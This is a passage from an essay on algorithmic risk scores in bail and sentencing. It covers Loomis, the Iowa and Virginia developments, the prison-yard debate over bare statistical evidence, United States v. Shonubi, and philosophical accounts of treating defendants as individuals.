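The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to warnings in general than about Wisconsin's judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that lay participants in such experiments, unlike experts, aren't making real decisions. Judges have more experience, but they also have to answer for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime. How officials present a score may matter too. Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions when the same predictions came with recommendations, according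 to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*.

### Rulings and laws since Loomis

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017 (Wikipedia, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), so the Wisconsin decision stood but did not bind other states.

Iowa's highest court left the same question undecided in 2018. According to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018), an appeals court had found that a judge abused his discretion by considering risk tools that no statute or administrative rule specifically authorized. The Iowa Supreme Court (2018) then held that defendants couldn't make the due process argument for the first time on appeal. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) reports that the court disposed of three challenges this way. A defendant therefore has to raise the argument at the sentencing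 hearing, when his lawyer may know very little about the tool.

Iowa's courts have since accepted the scores. In a 2021 case summarized by the Iowa Judicial Branch, the appeals court held that state law allows them as "pertinent information". Demetrias Martin later argued that Iowa's tool wasn't the "validated risk assessment" that another statute calls for, as the Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Demetrias Alan Martin* explains. A case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, reports that he didn't get a new sentencing hearing either.

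Virginia has put a rule about human judgment into law. An earlier version of the bill, published by the Virginia General Assembly, would have barred officials from deciding bail, sentencing or parole "solely on the basis of" an AI tool's prediction, which was close to the rule in *Loomis*. The governor then proposed new wording about a human decision-maker, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services. The final law, in the Code of Virginia (2025), requires a judge or other responsible official to make the decision and forbids making it "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

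The final wording seems weaker. A judge who adopted a tool's recommendation without considering anything else would have violated the earlier version, but could argue that she satisfied the final one by making the decision herself. The law also makes the use of a prediction subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law". This preserves a defendant's existing objections but doesn't require anyone to disclose the formula he would need to challenge his score.

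## The prison yard example: why group statistics seem too little to convict

The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with Eric Loomis that group data can't identify a particular high-risk offender, but it didn't explain what such data lack. Philosophers have mostly studied that question through an imaginary trial for a past crime.

One hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. One refuses to join in, and nobody can tell which. Prosecutors charge Jones, who was in the yard, and have no other evidence about him. The probability that he took part is 99 per cent, yet most people think a court should not convict him. Now suppose nobody knows how many prisoners attacked the guard, but a witness testifies that she saw Jones do it. Many people would convict him on her word, even if such testimony is right only 95 per cent of the time. People who would convict on the testimony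 but not on the statistics therefore accept a 5 per cent risk of a wrongful conviction while rejecting a 1 per cent risk.

Nesson, a Harvard law professor, devised the example in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences* (1979) while criticizing laws that let jurors infer one element of a crime from another fact that often accompanies it. He thought that proof beyond reasonable doubt ruled out an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt". In a passage that appears in Harvard Wiki's *Prison Yard (1979)*, he asked why judges would throw out the prison yard case when they might let a jury hear a much weaker one, with only two men in the yard and some circumstantial evidence against one of them. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, credits the version with 100 prisoners to Mike Redmayne. Other people share philosophers'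 reluctance to convict. Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed it and call it the Wells effect, after a 1992 study by Wells.

Convicting everyone in the yard would have a positive predictive value of 99 per cent, since 99 of the 100 convicted men would be guilty. It would also have a false positive rate of 100 per cent, because the only innocent man would be convicted too. But concern for the innocent doesn't fully explain the reluctance to convict. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, whereas acquitting everyone in the yard would let 99 guilty people escape to spare one innocent man.

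### A causal link to the crime

Thomson (1986) suggests in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that people want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to what the defendant did. In Thomson's main example, a taxi weaving across the road forces Mrs Smith to swerve and crash, breaking both her legs. She couldn't see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operated six of every ten taxis in town that night. A civil court needs only a probability above 50 per cent, yet most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

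They would be less uneasy if a witness thought the taxi looked red, because a red taxi would explain what the witness saw. Evidence can also concern a cause of the accident, such as a drunken party that Red Cab gave its drivers that evening, or it can share a cause with the accident. If a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks further on, its driver's drunkenness could explain both crashes.

In the prison yard, Jones's attack would explain why a witness remembers it. Chiao objects that his attack would also help explain the statistic, since without him only 98 prisoners would have taken part. But Thomson requires more than a causal link. When several people fit the evidence, something that distinguishes the defendant from the others has to play a causal role. If Jones and the man who stood aside had swapped roles, the count would still be 99, so it doesn't distinguish them.

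Thomson thinks the causal link matters because without it a correct verdict is a matter of luck. Suppose Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred can be 95 per cent confident that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it, and if Bert does lose, Alfred was lucky to be right. A jury that convicted Jones on the statistics alone would be in the same position, except that officials will punish Jones because of its verdict. Thomson therefore thinks jurors need evidence that guarantees guilt. In a criminal trial they must be sure beyond reasonable doubt that they have such evidence, while in a civil trial it need only be more probable than not that they have it.

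Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) object in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* that jurors can't use this test. If the witness is mistaken, Jones's attack didn't cause her testimony, so jurors would have to know whether he is guilty before they could tell what kind of evidence they had. Thomson can reply that jurors only have to be sufficiently sure of the causal link. But that makes it harder to see why a 95 per cent chance of having a guarantee should be worth more than a 99 per cent chance of being right. Thomson admits that it is very hard to say why individualized evidence makes people more willing to impose liability. She sympathizes with the demand for such evidence but doesn't claim to have proved that the demand is justified.

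### Evidence that depends on whether he did it

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference by asking what would have happened if the defendant were innocent. They call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If you believe your lottery ticket lost only because the odds against it were a million to one, you would believe the same thing if it had won. If you believe it because you checked the numbers in a newspaper, you would probably have found out about a win. Most people would say that you know the ticket lost in the newspaper case but not in the other, even if the chance of error is the same in both.

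If Jones had not attacked the guard, the witness would probably not have said that he did. But the statistic would still have been at least 98 out of 100, and a court willing to convict on 99 would presumably have convicted him anyway. Sensitivity therefore distinguishes the two cases without having to settle what counts as an appropriate cause.

But Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. One convicts only on evidence that meets the philosophers' standards. The other convicts fewer innocent people, but its evidence doesn't always meet those standards. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

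Their own reason for distrusting statistics is that people need an incentive to obey the law. They adapt it from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence, which, like statistics, is fixed before someone decides whether to commit a crime. Suppose that when courts rely on witnesses, a prisoner who joins the attack has a 60 per cent chance of conviction, and one who stands aside has a 2 per cent chance. Standing aside then lowers his chance of conviction by 58 percentage points. If courts convict everyone who was in the yard, standing aside makes no difference. Sensitivity and the incentive both depend on whether the court would punish a prisoner if he stayed out of the attack. For the incentive, this matters before the attack, when he is deciding whether to join. For sensitivity, it matters at trial, when the question is whether the court would have punished him if he had stayed out.

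The incentive argument doesn't fully fit the prison yard example, because a prisoner deciding what to do may not know that 98 others will attack. Enoch and colleagues accept that incentives vary between crimes, and that their argument also seems to count against evidence of motive, which courts use without much worry. Chiao adds that many people know little about how courts treat evidence, and that people refrain from assault for moral reasons as well as from fear of punishment.

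The argument also means that the case against statistics depends on circumstances. If convicting Jones would not weaken anyone's incentives, Enoch and colleagues would see no practical reason to ignore the 99 per cent figure and would consider any remaining discomfort mistaken. They insist in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* that their account of knowledge was never meant to justify rules of evidence.

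### Whether statistics can justify belief

Other philosophers think that statistics can justify high confidence but not belief. Lara Buchak imagines that someone's phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. Even if men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, the owner shouldn't believe that Jake took it, or blame him. Blame depends on how bad the act was, not on how likely the person is to have done it. Similarly, a court must either convict Jones of the whole assault or acquit him, and can't convict him of something less to reflect the 1 per cent chance that he is innocent.

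On Martin Smith's account, belief requires normic support. Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if the evidence being true and the conclusion false would need more explanation than both being true. If a video showed Jones hitting the guard but he was innocent, someone would have to explain the video, perhaps by finding that an employee had tampered with it. His innocence despite the statistic would need no explanation, because one of the 100 prisoners had to be innocent. Schmidt and colleagues prefer this account partly because jurors can apply it without first knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

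Michael Pardo instead asks whether a belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. A verdict against Jones would not be safe, since he might easily have been the one who stood aside. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend sensitivity against this alternative and repeat their doubts about basing legal policy on either condition.

All these accounts have to explain why a defendant should care. According to Chiao, the philosopher Georgi Gardiner argues that a court wrongs an innocent man if all it can say about his conviction is "you win some you lose some". Chiao replies that the man is wronged because he is innocent, and that years in prison are no easier to bear if a mistaken witness put him there. Chiao seems right about the harm, but at trial the man could have questioned a witness about the light or her eyesight, whereas he can't challenge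 the count because it is correct.

### Charles Shonubi's seven earlier trips

The best-known real counterpart is *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In December 1991, customs officers at JFK airport X-rayed Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Nigeria. Over two days he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin, and a jury convicted him of importing it.

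The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips. He assumed Shonubi had carried the same amount each time and multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, which gave 3,419.2 grams. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, this raised the recommended range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and Weinstein sentenced him to 151. The appeals court rejected the calculation in 1993 because it wanted "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or testimony.

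Weinstein then obtained records of 117 other Nigerian couriers caught at JFK in the same period with swallowed heroin. A government expert had a computer pick seven of their loads at random, add them up and repeat the process 100,000 times. He concluded that there was a 75 per cent probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the seven earlier trips. Weinstein settled on a total of 1,000 to 3,000 grams for all eight trips and, with an increase for perjury, again imposed a sentence of 151 months.

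The Second Circuit rejected this sentence too, because the records concerned what 117 other people had done. Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was itself an estimate, since a chemist had weighed the heroin in four balloons and multiplied the average by 103. The court answered that Shonubi hadn't objected to that estimate, that it concerned the crime he was convicted of, and that it rested on his own conduct. But relying on his own conduct wasn't enough by itself, since the court had also rejected Weinstein's first calculation, which used only Shonubi's own load. The court wanted evidence about the earlier trips themselves.

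The court sentenced him only for the heroin he carried on the day of his arrest. If he did smuggle heroin on the earlier trips, counting none for them is almost certainly less accurate than estimating the amount from other couriers, even though couriers who got caught may have carried unusual amounts. The court preferred counting none to lengthening a sentence based on other people's records.

The court did so for a narrower reason than the philosophers give. The guidelines punished uncharged drug dealing as severely as if a jury had convicted the defendant of it, so the court wanted a safeguard. It left open whether judges could use such statistics alongside specific evidence. In *United States v. Persaud*, the same court later accepted a judge's estimate of the amount of drugs in an unseized shipment. The judge had based the estimate on comparisons with seized shipments and other evidence.

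### The reply that all evidence is statistical

Weinstein had written that courts can't exclude probabilistic evidence because "all evidence is probabilistic". The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends a similar view, which Chiao draws on. When jurors believe a witness, they rely on generalizations about how well people see, remember and report events. If people were generally bad at this, there would be little point in calling witnesses.

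This means individualized evidence can't be defined as evidence that involves no generalization. That is less of a problem for Thomson, who accepts that our confidence in causes may ultimately rest on statistics. Generalizations about eyesight help a juror judge whether Jones's attack caused the witness's testimony, while the number of attackers doesn't help the juror judge any such causal link.

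Chiao also shows that courts are less consistent than the example suggests. They use statistics to decide whether a product's name confuses consumers, and in some mass injury cases where proof about each victim would cost too much. An Illinois court let a claim proceed against a company that had supplied 90 per cent of a manufacturer's bolts, but a federal court rejected one against a company that had supplied 75 to 80 per cent of a shop's tyres. Courts also convict people whom the police found by searching a DNA database, in cases that depend on how rare the DNA profile is. Enoch and colleagues answer that DNA evidence is sensitive, because an innocent man's DNA would probably not have been at the scene.

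Chiao proposes judging evidence by how often it leads to the truth across many cases. Suppose the police initially suspect everyone in a town of 9,900 people as well as the 100 prisoners. Convicting only those who were in the yard would then catch all 99 attackers and wrongly convict just one of 9,901 innocent people. But the false positive rate is this low only because the innocent people include the townspeople, who were in no danger of conviction once the police knew that the attackers were in the yard. Chiao accepts that ruling out such people isn't enough to make a method acceptable.

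Another argument against statistics is that courts should check whether the government may punish each particular person. Showing that it could rightly punish 99 men in the yard doesn't show that it may punish Jones. Chiao replies that courts also have to treat like cases alike, which requires them to compare people on a limited number of features. He concludes that greater accuracy always counts in favour of a method, though other values may outweigh it, so someone who accepts his conclusion can still acquit Jones.

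### From verdicts to forecasts

A risk score, unlike a verdict, concerns something that hasn't happened. An attack can leave bruises, fingerprints and memories, but a crime someone may commit next year has left no traces. Requiring a witness to that future crime would rule out every forecast, whether by a judge or a computer.

Thomson's other kinds of causal evidence are still available. A threat against a witness can be evidence of a plan that would cause a later attack. Even a criminal record could be individualized evidence about a man if a common cause, which might be an addiction, explains both his past thefts and his future ones. A tool that counts convictions doesn't check for a common cause, so it can give two men the same points for the same record even if one stole to buy drugs and has since stopped using them.

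Sensitivity is much harder to apply. Suppose a man with a high score goes on to reoffend. If he had stayed out of trouble instead, his age and record on the day of the assessment would have been the same, and so would his score. A judge's estimate from the same file would be insensitive too, so insensitivity can't be a reason to prefer the judge.

Chiao thinks bail is a poor case for the objection. A verdict is about whether Jones did something, and the probability expresses our uncertainty about that. At a bail hearing, the claim to be shown is that the defendant poses an elevated risk, so probability is part of the claim. Judges also generalize, as the one who sentenced Loomis did, and their generalizations are usually untested.

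This is a good reason to admit statistics as evidence of risk, but it doesn't settle how much risk justifies jail. In the yard, 99 per cent seems too little to convict. In Broward County, even on ProPublica's uncorrected figures, about 39 of every 100 people with higher-risk scores were not arrested again. Anyone who accepts detention on such scores has to explain why a court may jail people on much weaker evidence when they have not yet done what it fears. One answer is that detention isn't meant as blame. Another is that courts can respond to risk by degrees, with reminders or supervision, whereas a verdict has to be guilty or not guilty. Neither answer does much to justify a judge adding years to a sentence because of a forecast.

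### Extending the objection to sentences and services

Schmidt and colleagues apply the objection to sentencing, using Loomis's case. They think using bare statistics to lengthen someone's sentence is about as unjust as using them to convict, and they add Jorgensen's argument that people have a right to individual treatment. In their view, a severe sentence based on a forecast needs evidence that this person in particular will reoffend. A COMPAS score doesn't provide that evidence, because no explanation is needed if someone with a high score doesn't reoffend.

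Schmidt and colleagues contrast the score with testimony from a man's mother, who says he has been taking harder drugs, becoming less reliable and getting into more trouble with the police. If he suddenly stopped committing crimes, people would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion or a stable relationship. Her evidence therefore gives normic support to the forecast. They don't claim that such evidence is more reliable than the score.

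The contrast is less clear than they suggest. A questionnaire could record the same drug use, missed appointments and arrests that his mother describes. If his recovery would need explaining after her account, it is hard to see why it wouldn't after an official wrote down the same facts. His mother may know why these things happened, which would be an advantage. But then the problem with the score is that it uses too little information, and a better tool or a longer interview could reduce that problem.

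They also extend the incentive argument. A prisoner who will be classed as high risk whatever she does has less reason to change. This is a stronger objection to scores built only on fixed facts, such as age at first arrest, than to PATTERN, which takes off points for completed programmes. Even a score based on past convictions gives people some reason not to acquire a record, and Enoch and colleagues make a similar point about character evidence.

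Some philosophers go further and object to algorithms that allocate help. They argue that when mistreatment is the reason for a social worker to visit a child, officials should decide on evidence that justifies a belief about whether that particular child is being mistreated. Suppose a county uses public records to score calls to a child protection hotline and doesn't investigate one call because only three in ten similar children are mistreated. That statistic doesn't justify believing that this child is safe. On Thomson's account, the argument doesn't apply to software that examines photographs of diabetic patients' eyes and decides who should see a specialist. The disease itself causes the damage in the photograph, so the evidence is individualized even though the software was trained on data from other patients.

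The objection may rule out too much when applied to the hotline. A county with too few social workers to visit every child has to choose whom to visit, and sending them where mistreatment is most likely doesn't require anyone to believe that the other children are safe. Defenders of the objection accept that accuracy and other values can outweigh it. Enoch and colleagues think some decisions about allocating resources don't raise even an initial suspicion about using statistics.

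## Jorgensen's test for using predictions in criminal law

In a 2021 paper, Jorgensen argues that police and courts may act on statistical predictions that meet three conditions, although few of the tools they use now would qualify. Her position is less strict than that of Schmidt and colleagues, who think sentencing people on risk scores violates a right to be treated as an individual and cite her in support of that right.

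### What the right protects

Statistical treatment can be very personal, so Jorgensen rejects the natural idea that treating people as individuals means treating them in a more personal way. Bernard Harcourt, a law professor and critic of actuarial methods, has stressed that a tool can fit a sentence to one offender's exact combination of features. COMPAS can draw on up to 137 features. If people only wanted personal treatment, a longer questionnaire would satisfy them.

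Lippert-Rasmussen adds that personal treatment can leave someone worse off and can conflict with applying the law equally to everyone. A speed limit that varied with each driver's reflexes would be more personal than a single limit, but not obviously fairer.

Jorgensen thinks the real objection to a risk score is that it depends on how other people behaved. She bases the right to individualized justice on a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. The benefits include being able to predict what will lead to punishment and to hold officials to account. The burdens include searches, detention and the risk of wrongful conviction. She holds that officials must be able to justify their procedures to each person subject to them, and that good average results aren't enough to do this.

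Suppose police search everyone who lives on a certain street, and this prevents 20 burglaries a year across the city. A law-abiding resident whom they search every week can accept that the policy works and still object to it. His neighbours' crimes don't weaken his claim to be left alone, and unless he gains enough from the policy himself, the benefit to the rest of the city doesn't compensate him.

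The right also applies where no algorithm is involved. Cash bail lets defendants go home before trial if they pay a deposit. Jorgensen cites a median amount of $10,000 and a median income of $15,109 a year for people who stay in jail because they can't pay. A judge who studied each defendant's life before setting bail at $10,000 would still put most of the burden on the poor.

### The three conditions

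A feature that officials use to predict crime has to meet these conditions:

- Control: people must be able to avoid the feature through their own deliberate choices.
- Transparency: people must be able to find out which features count and roughly how, so that they can avoid them or campaign against their use.
- Burdens: if using the feature imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the same people must gain enough from it to outweigh them.

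She also accepts unavoidable burdens that people share fairly. A roadblock where police breath-test every driver might qualify.

A feature passes the test only if people can realistically control it. A poor family could in principle leave a high-crime neighbourhood, but if they have little real chance of doing so, their address fails. Even a feature that people can control may be too private to use. Jorgensen cites the legal scholar Barbara Underwood, who warned in 1979 that attaching penalties to private behaviour also threatens autonomy. For instance, people shouldn't have to consider their risk score when deciding whether to marry.

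COMPAS fails the transparency condition because its formula is secret, while the PSA passes because its points are published. Police sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that criminals would otherwise game the system. Jorgensen answers that gaming is a problem only if a predictive feature is loosely connected to crime and people can easily change it without changing their criminal behaviour. If police watch for large purchases of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be used in bombs, publicity makes it harder to prepare an attack and lets farmers explain their purchases. If a feature is so loosely connected to crime that publicity would make it useless, the state usually can't justify the burdens that using it places on innocent people.

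Transparency also rules out most machine learning that searches for unexpected patterns. Suppose a model links changing your phone number twice in a year to a higher chance of arrest. A man who did this last spring couldn't have known that it would count against him, so the model in effect applies a new rule retroactively. Jorgensen thinks courts would lose little by giving up such models, because they had not reliably predicted arrests better than simple rules, with accuracy levelling off at 65 to 70 per cent. Courts could lose more by giving up better models, but using those models would still be unfair to the man.

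### Six common inputs

The control condition excludes much of what present-day tools use:

| Input | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Fails | Nobody can change it |
| Prior arrests | Fail | Police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, and do so more in some places |
| Prior convictions | Probably pass | Law-abiding people can usually avoid them |
| Employment | Probably fails | People can apply for jobs but can't make anyone hire them |
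| Neighbourhood | Fails | Many residents can't afford to move |
| Friends' arrests | Fail | They depend on what other people and the police do |

Jorgensen explicitly excludes age, earlier contact with the police, neighbourhood, and acquaintances' arrest records. She lists employment among the measures of disadvantage but doesn't say whether courts may use convictions. The best argument for using them is that a court has established that the person broke a law he could have obeyed. But some innocent people plead guilty to get out of jail, and heavy policing makes conviction more likely for the same conduct. A conviction may also pass the control condition but still lead to an unfair burden if a judge uses it to add years to a sentence for a later, minor crime.

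These exclusions could make predictions less accurate. Jorgensen cites Dressel and Farid (2018), who found that a model using only age and the number of prior convictions predicted rearrest at least as well as COMPAS. Her test excludes age and might exclude prior convictions. She also notes that tools based only on fixed facts have mostly predicted better than tools that add changeable ones, such as current drug use. A tool limited to the few changeable facts that pass her test would probably predict worse than either, and she doubts it would be accurate enough to justify its use.

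Excluding age also creates a problem for her own principle. A tool that ignores age overstates older men's risk if younger men with the same record reoffend more often, just as a tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk. A court could then jail older men whom it would have released if the tool had counted age. These men could object that they bear a burden because of other people's crimes, which is the complaint that the right is supposed to support. The test avoids this result only if the court stops detaining people based on such scores.

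### Street crime and white-collar crime

Jorgensen concludes that her test rules out the most common uses of risk tools in bail decisions and against street crime, such as burglary, car theft and assault. The features that predict these crimes mostly measure poverty, so acting on them further burdens disadvantaged people because of their disadvantage. She also thinks predicting any one street crime has little social value compared with the harm to someone whom the tool wrongly flags. Crimes such as homicide are very hard to predict, and the harm from a theft is usually small enough to compensate. If poverty drives street crime, watching people with certain features may not deter them much.

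Jorgensen's claim about social value is too sweeping. A serious assault is a major loss that money can't make good, and COMPAS predicted violence in Broward County better than chance. Her argument about who bears the burden is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how hard the crimes are to predict.

Jorgensen is more willing to allow predictions about white-collar crime, which includes financial fraud and wage theft. In her view, these crimes are more predictable and each one has more victims. The people investigators would wrongly flag are mostly well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them, and they are less likely to belong to a group that already faces injustice. She even thinks the objections to secret predictors are much weaker for these crimes.

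Some of this fits badly with the rest of her account. An honest accountant audited because of an algorithm could say that the number of people fraudsters cheat doesn't justify burdening her, just as the resident in the earlier example could say that preventing burglaries elsewhere didn't justify searching him. The better defence is that an audit is a small burden. That supports using predictions to decide whose accounts to check, but not to convict anyone or lengthen a sentence.

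Courts might try to avoid the burdens by using scores only to release people. Jorgensen is wary of this because only people without the marks of disadvantage would benefit. She fears that once only marginalized people remained in jail, there would be less political pressure to help them, so a partial reform could be worse than none. But suppose a county would otherwise detain 100 people, and a tool helps it release 40 of them safely. Jorgensen's fear about future politics would justify keeping those 40 in jail only if strong evidence supported it.

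### Respect for a person's choices

Other philosophers think that treating people as individuals depends on how officials form judgments about them. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, on which treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can be statistical. A judge who knew that a defendant had a steady job would fail this standard if she looked only at his PSA score, but she could meet it by also considering the job.

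The definition also implies that if race improves predictions and the court knows a defendant's race, leaving it out means failing to treat him as an individual. Lippert-Rasmussen can accept this because he thinks equality sometimes requires officials to ignore differences between people. But then a defendant who wants fair treatment may have good reason not to want individual treatment in this sense. Beeghly objects that the definition also can't explain why ignoring information wrongs anyone, since someone could fail to use everything she knows about a cup in her cupboard without wronging the cup.

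Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, tries to supply the missing explanation. He argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can reflect on their desires and partly shape their own lives. Respecting them means giving reasonable weight to available evidence of the choices through which they have shaped their lives, and making predictions in a way that leaves room for them to choose differently in future. In his example, someone applies to become a lawyer and is rejected because of a criminal record, despite clear evidence of rehabilitation. The applicant can complain that the decision-makers ignored what he had made of himself.

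Eidelson doesn't object to statistics, or even to inferences from race, as long as they don't displace this evidence. He would therefore allow a court to use age, which Jorgensen's test excludes, if it also considered what the defendant had done with his life. His argument gives a court more reason to object to a rigid grid that turns scores into decisions than to the scores themselves. If a man has stopped using drugs since his last conviction, the judge should be able to take that into account, whether or not it affects his score.

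His requirement about future choices is harder to apply. As Beeghly argues, it can't forbid every prediction from group membership without becoming absurd, and a statistical claim allows for the possibility that the person will act differently. A score of 60 per cent already does this. Read narrowly, the requirement excludes very few risk scores. It would exclude a prediction that someone is certain to reoffend, but no serious tool produces such predictions.

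Both accounts also depend on what information is "reasonably available". A court that allows three minutes for each bail hearing may have only the risk score, and could then satisfy either standard because it has learned so little about the defendant. To avoid this, "reasonably available" information would have to include what the court could have learned in a longer hearing.

Munch and Knudsen point out in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* that disrespecting someone's autonomy isn't always the same as ignoring their individuality. Wrongly locking someone up disrespects their autonomy but does not obviously ignore their individuality, since a judge could listen carefully to everything about a defendant and then jail him needlessly. That defendant's complaint is about the burden of being jailed, which Jorgensen's account explains better than Eidelson's.

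### A presumption of harmlessness

The philosopher Antony Duff thinks the state should presume that people are harmless. In a passage Jorgensen quotes, he writes that respect for autonomy forbids calling anyone criminally dangerous "unless and until by his own criminal conduct" he makes himself so. Alec Walen similarly holds that a state must normally presume its citizens to be law-abiding. On these views, belonging to a group can't defeat the presumption, however high the group's crime rate is. *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* (Duff, 2013) extends the presumption of innocence beyond the trial and bases it on the trust that citizens owe each other and that the state owes them.

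This gives strong protection to someone with no criminal record who is awaiting trial. A court could not detain him on the grounds that he is young and unemployed and lives in a poor neighbourhood, even if most people like him were later arrested. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes the related point that criminal law assumes people can form intentions, act on them and influence an open future, whereas a risk tool can be used without establishing why a particular defendant might stay out of trouble.

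The presumption gives much less protection after a conviction. If the defendant's own crime defeats it, a judge can use a risk score at sentencing without violating it, so Jorgensen thinks it can't be the whole of the right. It is also unclear how much of the presumption a conviction defeats. Shoplifting shows that someone is willing to steal, but it doesn't obviously entitle the state to treat him as violent. A court that relied on a statistical link between theft and later violence would again be judging him by what other thieves did.

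Jorgensen adds a reason for caution that doesn't require a presumption. Before harming someone, officials need resilient confidence, which a little more information would be unlikely to change. Suppose a defendant has a 60 per cent score, but the rate is 30 per cent among similar people who have just started drug treatment. If the court hasn't asked about treatment, its confidence is fragile. More harmful decisions should rest on more resilient confidence, so fragile confidence might justify a text message about a court date but not six months in jail.

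### Desert and preventive detention

Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that making predictions fairer doesn't address the main issue, because punishment should depend on what people deserve. She concludes that negative retributivism is the theory of punishment that best fits Eidelson's idea of respect for autonomy. Under this theory, the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve. Punishments must be proportionate to the crimes, and worse crimes must receive heavier penalties. A crime that someone may commit in the future can't make him deserve more punishment for one he has already committed.

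Sabera uses Harcourt's work to argue that actuarial punishment is both unjust and ineffective. Prediction could backfire through its effect on deterrence. Suppose police move their checks to a group that a tool rates as riskier. If the extra attention prevents five crimes in that group, but the group police have stopped watching commits eight more, total crime rises by three. She also cites the philosopher Ian Hacking, who showed that labels can change how people see themselves and behave. A high risk score could therefore help produce the crime it predicts.

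Her theory clearly rules out adding time for risk to a sentence that is already as long as the offender deserves. It less clearly rules out using predictions below that limit. Suppose a burglary deserves at most four years, and a court releases low-risk burglars after two. High-risk burglars serve four, so nobody serves more than he deserves. Negative retributivism makes guilt necessary for punishment but doesn't require the state to impose every deserved year, and Sabera accepts that the theory leaves some room for concerns about the future. To object to the early releases, she would have to say that two equally guilty burglars must serve the same time. That would be a demand for equal treatment, the kind of comparative fairness she thinks other writers have overemphasized.

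Sabera also objects that allowing predictions for fraud but not for street crime gets the order of punishments wrong. The objection fails for extra scrutiny, since an audit isn't a punishment. But it works for longer sentences, which Jorgensen also mentions as a possible result of algorithms in financial cases. If an embezzler deserves four years and an armed robber five, adding two years for risk only to the embezzler's sentence would punish the lesser crime more heavily.

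Preventive detention, which means holding someone to stop a future crime, is a difficult case for her. Many legal systems accept it, though a person jailed before trial suffers much as a convicted prisoner does. If a court may detain someone because of what he might do, it is hard to see why it may not punish him for the same reason. Sabera replies that detention is justified only in rare cases of grave danger, when the suspicion rests on the person's own actions. She adds that posing a grave danger can be a form of desert, and that many of these actions, such as preparing an armed robbery, are already crimes.

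The appeal to desert stretches the idea too far. Someone with a dangerous infection poses a grave threat but may have done nothing to deserve confinement. If the state may quarantine him, it does so to protect others, and it owes him decent conditions and perhaps compensation. Jorgensen's requirement that suspicion rest on a person's actions is more convincing, but it doesn't exclude prediction. Buying a gun and watching a bank for a week is alarming because of what people who do such things usually do next. The requirement would still rule out detaining people for their age or address, and would therefore rule out most detention based on risk scores.

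Sabera would instead have governments use algorithms to look for causes of crime, and then design education or anti-poverty programmes that don't single anyone out for punishment.

### Evidence in a just world

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a test of where a prediction gets its value. They compare two systems that send police to the same minority neighbourhoods. One forecasts crime from historical records, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to locate crimes that have just happened. Both expose innocent residents to more police stops, but the forecasts seem less fair.

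They explain the difference by imagining a world without the relevant injustice. Cameras would still record crimes there. But if segregation and the withdrawal of investment had never concentrated poverty in certain neighbourhoods, past crime in those places would probably be much less useful to police for predicting future crime. To apply the test, one identifies why a piece of evidence predicts an outcome, checks whether that mechanism is part of an injustice, and considers whether the evidence would still be useful without that injustice. Crime records from a busy railway station pass, because crowds would attract pickpockets in a just world too.

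Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti think officials should be more cautious about using evidence that fails the test to punish or restrict people, but they don't propose banning it. In criminal risk assessment, neighbourhood, employment and prior arrests fail, while threats made during a crime and statements about planning to flee can pass. They don't discuss age, but it would probably pass, since young people would presumably still be more impulsive in a just world. Friends' arrests are harder to classify because friends would still influence each other, but their arrest records also reflect where police patrol.

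The counterfactual test permits some predictors that Jorgensen rejects. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti imagine a tool that predicts reoffending from stress hormones and heart rate, and they expect many people to find it less troubling than one that uses income and postcode. The first tool would fail Jorgensen's test, because people can't control their hormones. A man detained because of his heart rate would have an obvious complaint, even if no injustice had affected it. The counterfactual test identifies one reason to distrust evidence, but passing it isn't enough to make detention fair.

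Prior convictions are the hardest case. They might lose their predictive value in a just world if people reoffend because they return to the same unjust conditions, but would keep it if people reoffend because of a habit or a violent temper. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the test doesn't specify how much predictive value has to remain. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a conviction and 20 per cent of people without one are arrested within two years, and that in a just world the figures would be 30 and 10 per cent. People with a conviction would still be three times as likely to be arrested, but the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 20.

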